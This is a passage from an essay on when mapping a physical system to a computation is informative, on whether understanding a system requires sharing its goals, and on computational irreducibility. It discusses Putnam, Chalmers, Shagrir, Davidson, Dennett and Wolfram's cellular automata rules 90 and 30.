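| 12:03 | *r*<sub>3</sub> | 6, 0 | 7, 0 | B |

Each of the last three columns is a mapping that matches the rock's state at every step. By the simple mapping account, the rock has found that the answer for 48 and 18 is 6, and in the same three minutes that the answer for 35 and 21 is 7. But the interpreter did all the division. If they had mistakenly written "18, 11" in the second row, nothing in the rock would have revealed the error, and they learn nothing from the rock's state at 12:03 that they hadn't already worked out.

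The alternating column follows an example in an appendix to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988). State A recurs, so the mapping pairs it with a group of physical states, "*r*<sub>0</sub> or *r*<sub>2</sub>". The construction works for any object whose total state never repeats. Putnam argued that this includes all ordinary objects, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks constantly affect them. He concluded that every such object realises every finite automaton, which is a machine with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. John Searle similarly claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

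Putnam and Searle were attacking the theory that a mind is a kind of program. If that theory were true and rocks ran every program, rocks would have minds. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, notes that computer scientists' efforts to replace slow algorithms with fast ones would also be pointless if every rock already ran both. Searle concluded that observers assign computations to objects, so cognitive science has no computations in the brain to discover. If he is right, someone who finds a mapping for an unfamiliar system has learned nothing about it. Philosophers still disagree about how to avoid this result. Kersten (2026), reviewing a recent attempt in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini’s The Physical Signature of Computation*, observes that it is surprisingly hard to justify the intuition that laptops compute and buckets of water don't.

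### What the rock would have done

In the best-known reply, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argues that Putnam's mapping matches only a trace, the series of states in a single run, whereas an automaton also has rules for runs that never happen. In a real implementation, therefore, whenever the system is in a state paired with *P*, however it got there, it must go on to a state paired with *P*'s successor. The rock fails this condition because a cloud passing over at 12:01 would have put it in some state that isn't in the table. It also has no state that stands for 100 and 35, or for 35 and 30, the pair that comes next in Euclid's algorithm.

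Many people would instead object that "*r*<sub>0</sub> or *r*<sub>2</sub>" is an artificial way to group states. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural groupings, and he thinks that whether something has a mind must be objective. Someone who only wants to know whether they have understood a system doesn't need that line to be objective, since understanding depends partly on the person who has it.

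Chalmers then shows that his own condition is still too weak. Suppose the rock contains a clock that ticks reliably forever, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The interpreter lists all the starting pairs of interest and lets dial position 1 stand for the starting pair 48 and 18, position 2 for 35 and 21, and so on. "Dial at 2, two ticks gone" then stands for 14 and 7, and once a run is over, all later ticks stand for its last pair. Clouds no longer matter, and every dial setting would have produced the right sequence. The rock now meets the condition for every pair on the list, but it still isn't dividing anything.

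Chalmers blames the type of automaton. Without inputs, an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states, and a clock can be matched to any such sequence. Inputs let the sequence branch, but a device that records its inputs can still be matched to every branch. For example, one device might output zero whatever number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first device has a dial and keeps a complete record of its inputs, it counts as an implementation of the second. Each history of inputs leaves a different record, so the interpreter can pair each record with the state the prime-checker would have reached. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but accepts it.

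Chalmers's solution is to require that the mapping respect the system's parts. The states of most real computations have components, such as the two numbers in Euclid's algorithm. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of values. One region of the rock would have to hold the first number and another the second. If someone changed only the second region, from the state for 18 to the state for 20, the rock would have to go on to the states for 20 and 8. Ordinary rocks have no such regions. An interpreter could try to get around this requirement by having every region keep a record of the whole system, but the records would grow too fast. In a system with three regions, they would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times as long after 100 steps.

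The impossibly large cheating system would still count as an implementation. Chalmers thinks it shouldn't, and suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he leaves the details to others. The condition about regions also excludes some real computers, such as those with virtual memory, which may store the same item in different places at different times. But if the interpreter may define the "parts" in any way they like, the condition no longer rules out the easy constructions. This matters for neural networks, where a single concept may correspond to a pattern spread over many units.

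Another objection is that it seems strange for something that never happens to make a difference. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, the claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. If a trace were enough for a mind, the weaker version would be as much of a problem as the original. Chalmers mentions an argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who doubts that blocking an idle connection in a system could change what the system experiences. This puzzle is serious for theories of consciousness but much less so for theories of understanding, because someone who can describe only the run they have watched doesn't know what the system will do next time.

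### One gate, two computations

Some systems meet all of Chalmers's conditions for more than one computation. Consider an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high:

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
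| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

In the third column, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. In the fourth, it is 1 if either input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Both mappings are short and hold for every input. One could dismiss the difference as a swap of labels, like reversing the encoding on the metal box.

An example from Shagrir, in which a higher voltage never stands for a lower digit, is harder to dismiss. His gate has three voltage levels. The output is high (7 to 10 volts) if both inputs are high, low (0 to 3 volts) if both are low, and medium (4 to 6 volts) otherwise. The gate computes AND if only high counts as 1, and OR if medium also counts as 1. Shagrir combines this gate with a second, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the pair adds two binary digits.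 The first gate gives the left-hand digit of the sum and the second gives the right-hand digit, so 1 and 1 produce 10, which is binary for two. If medium also counts as 1, the same device is two OR gates side by side.

Shagrir accepts that the device really performs both computations, independently of any observer. He thinks that which one we should use to classify the device and explain what it does depends on what its states represent. If medium and high outputs both stand for oranges and low outputs stand for apples, the relevant computation is OR. It would still be OR with two other fruits, because the choice depends on which voltages stand for the same thing.

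The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines computation by function instead of representation. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process its states according to a rule. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, he claims that not everything counts as a computer on this account, although one reader wondered whether simple enzymes might still qualify. To choose between AND and OR, Piccinini would look at what the gate is connected to. If its output controls a mechanical arm that moves when the output is high and stays still otherwise, the relevant computation is AND, and nobody has to decide what the voltages represent.

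Shagrir replies that the same problem can arise again in the arm. Suppose that on closer inspection the arm moves a long way when the output is high and a short way when it is medium. Whether the gate computes AND or OR now depends on whether a short movement counts as a movement. Asking whether it is long enough to reach an apple may not settle this, because it might reach only a small apple. Shagrir also describes a case where the two approaches disagree. If the arm moves only when the output is high, but medium and high both represent oranges, the function implies AND while the representation implies OR. He argues that only OR explains how the device sorts apples from oranges.

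Two other philosophers, Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo, avoid the choice. They take the computation to be the full three-level table and treat AND and OR as further descriptions of it. A drawback is that two devices that both use AND for the same job would perform different computations if one had an extra voltage level. Dewhurst concedes that, taken to its extreme, his argument might imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent. Coelho Mollo accepts that devices with different numbers of levels are never equivalent.

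The three-level table has a clear advantage for someone trying to understand an unfamiliar device, because it predicts every output and both AND and OR follow from it. They can work out the table without knowing what the device is for. But they can't tell from the table alone whether the device was meant to add, or whether a medium output is an answer or a fault. To tell that, they have to know what the output is for, as with the burnt-out lamp, but they don't have to share the goal.

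### Work hidden in the mapping

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, make the mapping part of the definition of computing. They distinguish computers that people built with a mapping in mind from systems such as brains, ant colonies and turbulent fluids, for which scientists have to infer or impose one. Let *f* now be the law by which the physical system changes between times *t* and *t*′, and *g* the rule by which the abstract machine changes. An encoding φ assigns to each state *y* of the machine a set of physical states, and no two of these sets overlap. The system emulates the machine if

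*f*(*t*, *t*′, φ(*y*)) ⊆ φ(*g*(*t*, *t*′, *y*))

for every state *y* and all pairs of times. In practice, the interpreter picks any physical state that stands for *y*, lets the system run, and looks up which set it has landed in. That set must stand for the state that the machine would have reached. Reading φ backwards, from physical states to machine states, gives what Wolpert and Korbel call the decoding map.

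On this definition, it makes no sense to ask what a system computes without specifying a mapping. The general answer is the set of all the machines the system emulates, which is often infinite. For example, a laptop that can run any program counts as a chess computer if the interpreter considers only starting states in which a chess program is loaded.

Wolpert and Korbel point out that people usually assume, almost always without stating it, that the mapping must not do the computing itself. Suppose someone claims that a pair of bookshelves can factor numbers. To enter 91, they put 7 books on one shelf and 13 on the other, wait a minute, and read off 7 and 13. The person had to factor 91 to know where to put the books, and the shelves only had to stay as they were. To exclude such cases, Wolpert and Korbel suggest limiting the time for calculating the encoding and the decoding, for instance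 to a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Nobody knows an ordinary algorithm that factors large numbers within such a limit, so it would rule out the bookshelves for large numbers.

The same idea shows what is wrong with the clock and dial. They can satisfy the formula, since every position of the dial leads through the right sequence. But to find out what "dial at 2, two ticks gone" stands for, the interpreter has to start with 35 and 21 and carry out two steps of Euclid's algorithm. A polynomial limit on the mapping wouldn't rule this out, because Euclid's algorithm runs in polynomial time. The limit can also be too strict. Wolpert and Korbel note that for a very hard computation one might want to allow a mapping as powerful as the computation itself. Comparing the work in the mapping with the work the system is supposed to be doing is therefore better than setting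 one limit for every case.

### When a mapping is informative

The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky described a simple device that contrasts with the rock. Three insulated containers hold equal amounts of water at 20, 30 and 70 degrees. When someone removes the barriers between them, the water settles at 40 degrees, the average. Bozşahin (2018), in *Computers Aren’t Syntax All the Way Down or Content All the Way Up*, doubts that this is computation, because he thinks nature doesn't compute by itself. In his view, there is averaging only when a person encodes numbers as temperatures and decodes the result. Whether or not this counts as computing, the interpreter can learn something from the mapping. They can decide to read the temperatures as numbers before they start, and the final temperature then gives them an answer they didn't supply.

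The interpreter should therefore fix the mapping in advance. In practice, this can't be done for the rock, because nobody could say at noon which exact state it would be in at 12:03. The person writing the table has to wait and then put "6, 0" next to whatever state turns up. An interpreter can still use data to choose a mapping, as long as the mapping is fixed before they see the data that tests it. Ventris revised his sound values for years, but he had settled on them before he read the tablet with the drawings of vessels.

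A mapping should also be simpler than the system's behaviour, and easier to apply than the computation is to carry out. The encoding for the metal box takes a sentence or two and covers all 65,536 settings, while the table for the rock needs a new row every minute, so the table fails Freeborn's test of compression. Simplicity depends partly on the interpreter's vocabulary, since a rule about remainders is short only for someone who has the concept of a remainder. Two mappings can also be equally simple, as with AND and OR, so an interpreter can rule out the empty mappings and still have more than one good mapping left.

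The mapping must hold for cases that weren't used to find it. The interpreter might work it out from some of the box's settings and test it on others. This catches most bad mappings, but it can miss rare exceptions. If the box added correctly except when both rows were set to 255, a random sample of 1,000 settings would have only about a 1.5% chance of including the exception.

Finally, the mapping should predict what happens when the interpreter changes something inside the system. If a certain state in the chip is the carry from the rightmost column, then clearing that state with the switches set to 37 and 5 should change the sum from 42 to 40. Researchers who study neural networks call this kind of match a causal abstraction, though it too becomes trivial if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. A chip that stored all 65,536 answers would light the same lamps as one that added, but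 the interpreter would find no carry inside it to clear.

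## Explaining a system by its goals, and whether they must be shared

An interpreter can learn a good deal about the box without asking what it is for, by clearing the carry inside it and seeing the sum change. A stranger who speaks an unknown language is harder to study this way, because the interpreter can't open the stranger's head and wouldn't know what to look for if they could. Several twentieth-century philosophers concluded that the interpreter must start by assuming the stranger is mostly like the interpreter. The case for shared goals rests largely on their arguments.

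### The rabbit, the yawl and the lion

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether people agree. But a rabbit's parts and a brief stage of its life are present whenever the rabbit is, so a speaker who meant either of those would agree on the same occasions. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide which local expression means "the same", and a different decision there can make a different translation of "gavagai" fit the same answers. Quine called this task radical translation, and held that conflicting translation manuals could all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say.

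The linguist settles on "rabbit" because English speakers divide the world into things like rabbits. Quine thought this was unavoidable. He writes that when we translate, we are "bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own" (quoted in Davidson 1974, *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*).

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, argued that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes at the same time. Suppose a ketch sails by and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands. Either the friend has misjudged the boat, or he uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and nothing blocks his view, the second explanation is more plausible. His remark depends on both the meaning of the word and his belief about the boat, so the interpreter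 can't work out either from the remark alone. Davidson's interpreter assumes that the friend is right about the boat and works out the meaning from there.

An interpreter of a wholly unknown language has none of the thousands of familiar words they could rely on with a friend, so they have to apply the principle of charity to nearly everything the speaker holds true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls the principle's two parts coherence and correspondence. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs fit together, and that most of them are true by the interpreter's own standards. The principle allows for mistakes that anyone would expect, such as misjudging a boat against the sun. But Davidson insists that charity is not optional, because until the interpreter has matched many of the speaker's sentences with sentences of their own, they have no basis for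 calling anything a mistake. He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that other people have concepts or beliefs radically different from ours.

This argument is about beliefs, but Davidson also says that nobody can interpret speech without knowing a good deal about what the speaker intends and wants. According to *Finding Value in Davidson* (2020), he thought a principle of charity must also apply to desires. The interpreter would then have to find the speaker's desires largely reasonable, which comes close to requiring shared goals.

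The philosopher David Lewis made the requirement more exact in *Radical interpretation* (1974). He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the mass and charge of each particle in him, his whole physical history, and which of those facts depend on which. Even with this complete knowledge of the mechanism, we need further principles to work out what Karl believes and wants and what his words mean. One is that his beliefs and desires must make his behaviour rational. If his arm goes up at a bus stop, he might want the bus and believe that drivers stop for a raised arm. But he might want the driver to go away and believe that a raised arm is an insult. To exclude such alternatives, Lewis adds a version of charity, which assumes that Karl believes and wants what we would in his place.

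The words "in his place" mean that Karl need not share any particular goal with the interpreter. Lewis asks that they share a method of learning from experience and a set of basic values, but both can lead to different results in different lives. Someone who has lived through droughts may hope for rain on their wedding day. An interpreter who hates rain can still see that they would hope for it too if they had lived the same life. Lewis (1983) later added, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl is not the only being of his kind. An interpreter who finds a puzzling state in Karl can ask what that state usually does in others like him.

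People often quote Ludwig Wittgenstein in support of a stronger view. "If a lion could talk," he wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "we could not understand him." Shortly before this, he describes a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions who has mastered the language but still can't make sense of the people. On a common reading, words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, and we share too few of a lion's activities to understand what it would say. *Charity Goes Deep* (Avramides, 2025) brings this tradition together with Davidson's and uses the philosopher Stanley Cavell's work to explain why charity isn't optional. But Wittgenstein's remark doesn't specify how much we would need to share, and people already have quite a lot in common with lions. Most people can understand a lion growling over a dead zebra, even if they don't want the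 zebra themselves.

### Goals as a way to predict

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, treats goals as a tool for prediction and describes three ways to predict what something will do. We take the physical stance when we predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts. We take the design stance when we assume that it works as designed and will ring at the set time, whether it contains brass wheels or a chip. When neither is practical, we can take the intentional stance. We then treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

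One of Dennett's examples is a chess computer. Nobody could trace its voltages fast enough to predict its next move, but a player who assumes that it wants to win can immediately predict that it won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have some merit. If there are 30 legal moves, this assumption cuts the options by a factor of five. Over ten of the computer's moves, it cuts the number of possible sequences by a factor of 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million. The player may still be unable to predict which of the remaining moves the computer will choose.

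Such predictions would be of little use if the method worked on everything. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which behaves exactly as a rational agent would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. The table that made the rock compute common divisors had the same defect.

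The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that only limited minds might need goals to explain behavior. Suppose Martians could predict everything people do, and even the closing figure on the stock exchange, from the motions of subatomic particles. Dennett answers with the example of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict exactly how his finger will move on the dial, but indefinitely many other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see this would have missed a real pattern. A defender of Nozick could reply that beings so good at physics could calculate the effect of every alternative movement and group the movements by result. They would then have rediscovered the order for 500 shares, the pattern Dennett accused them of missing.

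Dennett counts even a thermostat as a very simple case. We might say it believes the room is too cold and wants it to be warmer. But engineers could connect the same device to a water tank or a train, where it would regulate the level or the speed, so it is hard to justify saying its states are about temperature. If they gave it a camera, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, fewer other uses would suit it. With enough such connections, only one interpretation is practical. Similarly, the gates that could be read as an adder or as two ORs should allow fewer mappings in a system with many connections to its surroundings than on an isolated chip.

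An interpreter can explain a system by its goals without sharing them. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have. For people, he starts with desires such as survival, food and comfort, which most interpreters share. But what a system ought to want depends on what kind of system it is, and he also applies the method to spiders, and to clams that stay shut while they believe danger is near. Bizarre or harmful desires need a special explanation, but an interpreter can give one without having those desires.

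### Wolfram on mechanism and purpose

Wolfram holds that any process can typically be explained by its mechanism or by its purpose, and that either explanation may be much simpler than the other. In his November 2025 *Q&A about Future of Science and Technology*, he gives the example of a cat that grabs a mouse. It is much easier to say that the cat wanted to eat the mouse than to trace the electrical activity from its eye through its brain.

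In some cases in physics, the two are equally exact. Wolfram's note *Teleology* mentions the principle of least action, which dates from the eighteenth century. Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it two seconds later, and take the acceleration due to gravity as 10 metres per second squared. By the mechanical explanation, the ball leaves the hand at 10 metres per second, loses all of that speed in one second, and so reaches a height of 5 metres. The other explanation compares the different ways the ball could have spent the two seconds and picks the one with the least action, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over time. For paths of the form *h*(*t*) = *At*(2 − *t*), where *A* is the greatest height, the action is

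*S*(*A*) = (4/3)(*A*² − 10*A*).

This is −32 when *A* is 4, about −33.3 when *A* is 5, and −32 again when *A* is 6. The ball therefore reaches 5 metres, as before. We could predict the ball's motion perfectly by saying that it aims to keep its action low, but hardly anyone thinks that a ball has aims.

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram contrasts two cellular automata. In each, a row of black and white cells produces a new row, and each cell's new colour depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 110, a cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour was black, unless all three cells were black. Under rule 30, a cell becomes black if its left-hand neighbour was black and the other two cells were white, or if its left-hand neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. Rule 110 produces patterns with a local coherence that reminds people of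 machinery. Rule 30 also produces complex behaviour, but people tend to assume that none of it is coherent enough to serve a purpose. Yet rule 30 is useful for generating sequences that appear random. Finding this use did not change the rule, and Wolfram notes that we can describe it perfectly well by its mechanism alone.

Wolfram (2016), in *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, also claims that people usually accept a stated purpose only when a chain of consequences connects it to purposes of their own. In his example, someone from a thousand years ago would think it crazy to spend an hour walking on a treadmill. We could explain that people who do this sit all day at work, which is bad for them, and that walking keeps them healthy. The visitor would recognise health as a purpose at once. This claim is about what convinces people, and the treadmill would have its purpose even if the visitor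 remained unconvinced. The visitor also only has to recognise the final purpose, not share it, so a monk who no longer cared about his own health could follow the explanation just as well.

Wolfram's version of this idea allows for degrees. In the *Q&A*, he pictures minds as points in a space of possible rules, where the distance between two minds is the amount of computation needed to translate one into the other. He suspects that minds close enough for us to recognise are so rare that the universe probably isn't big enough to contain another, though he offers no measurement for this. If he is right about the distances, a mind with different purposes would take more computation to translate, but translating it wouldn't necessarily be impossible.

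Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed AI for more than four hours on a podcast in November 2024. The contents list of MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) includes about twenty minutes on teleological explanations of AI behaviour, which explain it by purpose rather than mechanism. A listener who writes as Tahp describes the conversation in *thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion*, though not neutrally, since Tahp largely agrees with Yudkowsky and found Wolfram frustrating. In Tahp's account, Wolfram began by asking what "wanting" is and whether using the word treats machines as people, and later found a more abstract way to talk about systems that steer towards goals. He also argued that an AI might have a conception of physics that is valid but totally alien to us. Tahp replies that we could describe the AI from our own point of view and ask whether it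 kills us.

*The Road to Wanting*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the looser word "wantlike" for behaviour that steers the world. By this standard, amoebas and thermostats have wantlike behaviour, but rocks don't. Yudkowsky warns of danger from machines whose goals differ from ours. People can understand this warning only if they can understand a goal, and attribute it to a machine, without sharing it.

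### Four interpreters

The opening section separated the claim that an interpreter must share a system's goal from the claims that they must know it and that they must have goals of their own. Chess opponents can follow each other's play without sharing a goal, since each wants to win and only one can. A spectator who doesn't care who wins can follow the game too.

Knowing the goal matters. Suppose a chess player leaves his queen where a pawn can take it. If he is trying to win, the move is a blunder or a trap. If he is a father who wants his daughter to win her first game, it is a good move. An interpreter who knows only the rules can't tell which it is.

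A codebreaker with enough text doesn't need to know the enemy's aims, but knowing them can help when the text is ambiguous. In 1942, American codebreakers were reading parts of Japanese naval messages about an attack on a place called "AF", which they suspected was Midway. They had the base there report by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, a Japanese message reported that AF was short of water. The trick relied on the codebreakers knowing what the Japanese navy would find worth reporting, even though they wanted its attack to fail.

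With rituals, sharing the goal seems to matter more. Wolfram remarks that anthropologists describe behaviour as ritual when they don't know its point, and that driving to and from work every day would look like a ritual to someone who didn't know about jobs. In the late 1920s the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa, who consulted an oracle by giving poison to a chicken. The questioner said beforehand what the chicken's death would mean, then checked the answer by testing a second chicken with the meanings reversed. An observer could describe every step without realising that the Azande were asking a question, and would see the second test as repetition. Evans-Pritchard did realise it, and although he didn't believe in witches, he ran his household by the oracle's answers and found this as satisfactory a method as any other he knew. He needed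 to know what the Azande wanted from the oracle, without having to share their beliefs. Taking up the practice himself may still have taught him things he wouldn't have learned by watching.

A physicist can explain a storm even though the storm has no goal to share or know. Wolfram defends the saying that the weather has a mind of its own by arguing that the atmosphere's computations are about as sophisticated as a brain's. But he also thinks that goals come from the particulars of a biological and cultural history like ours, so even on his view sophisticated computation doesn't give the storm a goal. The physicist still needs goals of their own to choose what to calculate. They would calculate tomorrow's wind speed at the harbour to warn fishermen, or might calculate how much heat the storm carries out of the tropics to study the climate, and both descriptions can be correct.

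### How much the interpreter must share

A defender of shared goals can reply that even enemies have a lot in common. Both navies at Midway knew that ships need fuel and sailors need water, and most people on both sides wanted to stay alive. Davidson held that disagreement is intelligible only against a shared background like this. But most of that background consists of beliefs, and it is not obvious how much of it must be goals.

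Suppose an animal can go through one of two doors. Someone puts food behind the left door, and the animal goes left. It may want food and believe that the food is on the left, or it may want to avoid food and believe that the food is on the right. We could choose between these explanations by assuming that the animal wants food, as we do, but we could also choose by assuming only that it is usually right about what it has just seen. Suppose we run 20 trials, and in each one the animal watches someone put food behind a randomly chosen door. If it goes to the food every time, the second explanation requires it to be wrong about where the food is in all 20 trials. If it goes to the other door every time, we can conclude that it avoids food, even though we don't share that goal.

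To draw this conclusion, the interpreter has to assume that the animal notices what happens in front of it, that its desires stay the same and that it acts on them. The interpreter also needs the concept of food, but doesn't need to want food. This example is easy because it has only two candidate goals. In general, the same behaviour is consistent with more than one goal.

The interpreter therefore needs some agreement in belief. Davidson thinks we must count others right in most matters. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *conceptual schemes*, causation is crucial to this view, because what someone believes depends partly on what caused the belief. Interpreter and speaker would then have to respond to many of the same things, which is easier if they live in the same surroundings. Dennett suggests that more than 90% of a person's beliefs are truths that matter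 to them and that their experience has made available. But he doubts that anyone could devise an agreed way to count beliefs, and without one, "most" can't serve as a threshold.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that interpretation requires charity. He argues that if Davidson were right, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds wouldn't arise, which he considers absurd. This won't persuade Davidson, who offers his theory partly as an argument against scepticism.

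Explaining a particular piece of behaviour requires less than either side of this dispute has in mind. The interpreter only needs to be right about the beliefs the behaviour depends on. A chess player has to assume that the opponent can see the board and knows how the pieces move, but it doesn't matter to the game whether the opponent also believes that rabbits are birds.

### What a part is for

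People also ascribe purposes to things that can't want anything, such as hearts and lamps. Tugby observes in *Teleology* that many explanations based on purpose are forward-looking, because they explain something by an outcome it tends to bring about. A knife, for example, is sharp because its function is to cut. Philosophers disagree about what gives a part its function.

In "Functional Analysis" (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins identifies a part's function with its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. On this account, the function of the carry in the metal box is to pass a 1 to the next column, because this helps the box add. The interpreter can find this out without knowing who built the box or why, but they have to choose which capacity to explain. A heart's pumping helps circulate blood, and its thumping helps a doctor detect disease, so either could count as its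 function. Cummins's account also has trouble with the burnt-out lamp, which currently contributes nothing.

Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and others base functions on history. In the versions that appeal to natural selection, hearts have the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce. Their thumping didn't help, so it isn't a function, even if doctors find it useful. A diseased heart still has a function that it fails to perform. For an artefact, the relevant history is its design, so the burnt-out lamp is faulty because someone installed it to light. The drawback is that an object may not reveal its history. If lightning struck a heap of scrap and happened to assemble an exact copy of the box, the copy would add just as well, but its parts would have no functions on this account.

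An interpreter needs an interest of their own to apply Cummins's account and some knowledge of the past to apply a historical one, but neither account requires them to share a goal with the system. For example, a vet can explain that the hooks on a tapeworm's head are for holding on to a dog's gut, even if the vet is about to give the dog a pill that makes the worm let go.

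## Computational irreducibility and what it rules out

An interpreter who knows a system's mechanism and purpose may still have to wait to see what it does. A clock can be predicted without waiting, because simple arithmetic shows that after a thousand hours the hour hand will be four hours further on. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if it allows no such shortcut, so that finding out what happens takes about as much work as running it. The simplest candidates are cellular automata with rules that fit on one line. The interpreter can see their whole mechanism, so hidden parts can't explain why they are hard to predict.

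### A shortcut for rule 90

Rules 30 and 110 are elementary cellular automata, in which a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells, each black (1) or white (0), have eight possible colourings, and a rule gives the middle cell's new colour for each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight results as a binary number, so 01011010 is rule 90 and 00011110 is rule 30.

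| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell, rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New cell, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. If a single cell is black at the start, the two rules produce these rows:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
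|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

You can find the colour of a cell in row 1,000 of rule 90 without computing the 999 rows before it. After two steps, a single black cell becomes two black cells, two places to the left and right of where it started. After four steps they are four places away, after eight steps eight places, and so on for every power of two. In a larger pattern, each black cell does this independently, and two copies that land on the same cell cancel out.

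1,000 is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, or 1111101000 in binary, so the automaton can reach row 1,000 in six jumps. At each jump, every black cell sends one copy left and one right. The six jumps produce 64 black cells, all in different places. If a copy's jumps to the right add up to *k*, its jumps to the left add up to 1,000 − *k*, and it ends up at position 2*k* − 1,000 from the starting cell. In general, the cell at step *t* and position 2*k* − *t* is black exactly when *t* has a 1 in every binary place where *k* does.

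For *k* = 8, which is 0000001000, the only 1 lines up with a 1 in 1111101000, so the cell at position −984 is black. For *k* = 4, which is 0000000100, the only 1 lines up with a 0, because none of the six jumps has length 4, so the cell at position −992 is white. Each answer requires comparing ten digits. Running the rule for 1,000 steps would take about a million cell updates, since the pattern grows by two cells at every step. Updating only the cells that could affect position −984 would still take nearly 9,000 updates.

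Nobody knows a shortcut like this for rule 30. The method fails because black cells don't act independently. Under rule 30, one black cell turns into 111. If the effects of two adjacent black cells cancelled where they overlapped, the cells would produce 1001, but they produce 1101. The pattern is still partly ordered. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on an amateur mathematics site, describes regular stripes on the left, a right side that never settles, and a centre column that passes the standard tests of randomness. That column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.

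In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) invited the public to solve three problems about Rule 30's centre column. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest* lists the problems, each with a $10,000 prize: whether the column never becomes periodic, whether black and white occur equally often on average, and whether the effort of computing its *n*th cell grows at least in proportion to *n*. According to *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler*, the first was still open in October 2026. The other two seem to have no accepted answer.

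Only the third question bears on irreducibility. If the answer is yes, rule 30 has no shortcut like the one for rule 90, where the effort grows only with the number of digits in *n*. But running rule 30 to row *n* takes around *n*² updates, so even then there could be a much faster method than running it.

### What Wolfram claims and what others have proved

Wolfram conjectured in the 1980s that most cellular automata with complex behaviour, and many systems in nature, are irreducible. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he writes that systems above a low threshold can typically perform computations as sophisticated as any there are. If so, a scientist's brain or computer is no more sophisticated than the system the scientist is trying to predict, and we shouldn't expect the scientist, in general, to predict what the system will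 do before it does it.

The best evidence for the principle comes from systems proved to be universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation that any computer can, given a suitable starting state. In a paper published in 2004, Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal. Its patterns include "particles" that travel across a regular background and collide, and Cook arranged them so that the collisions carry out a computation. His construction needs a starting row with repeating patterns that continue forever on both sides. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* presents a second case as new evidence. Alex Smith proved that a machine with two internal states and three symbols is universal.

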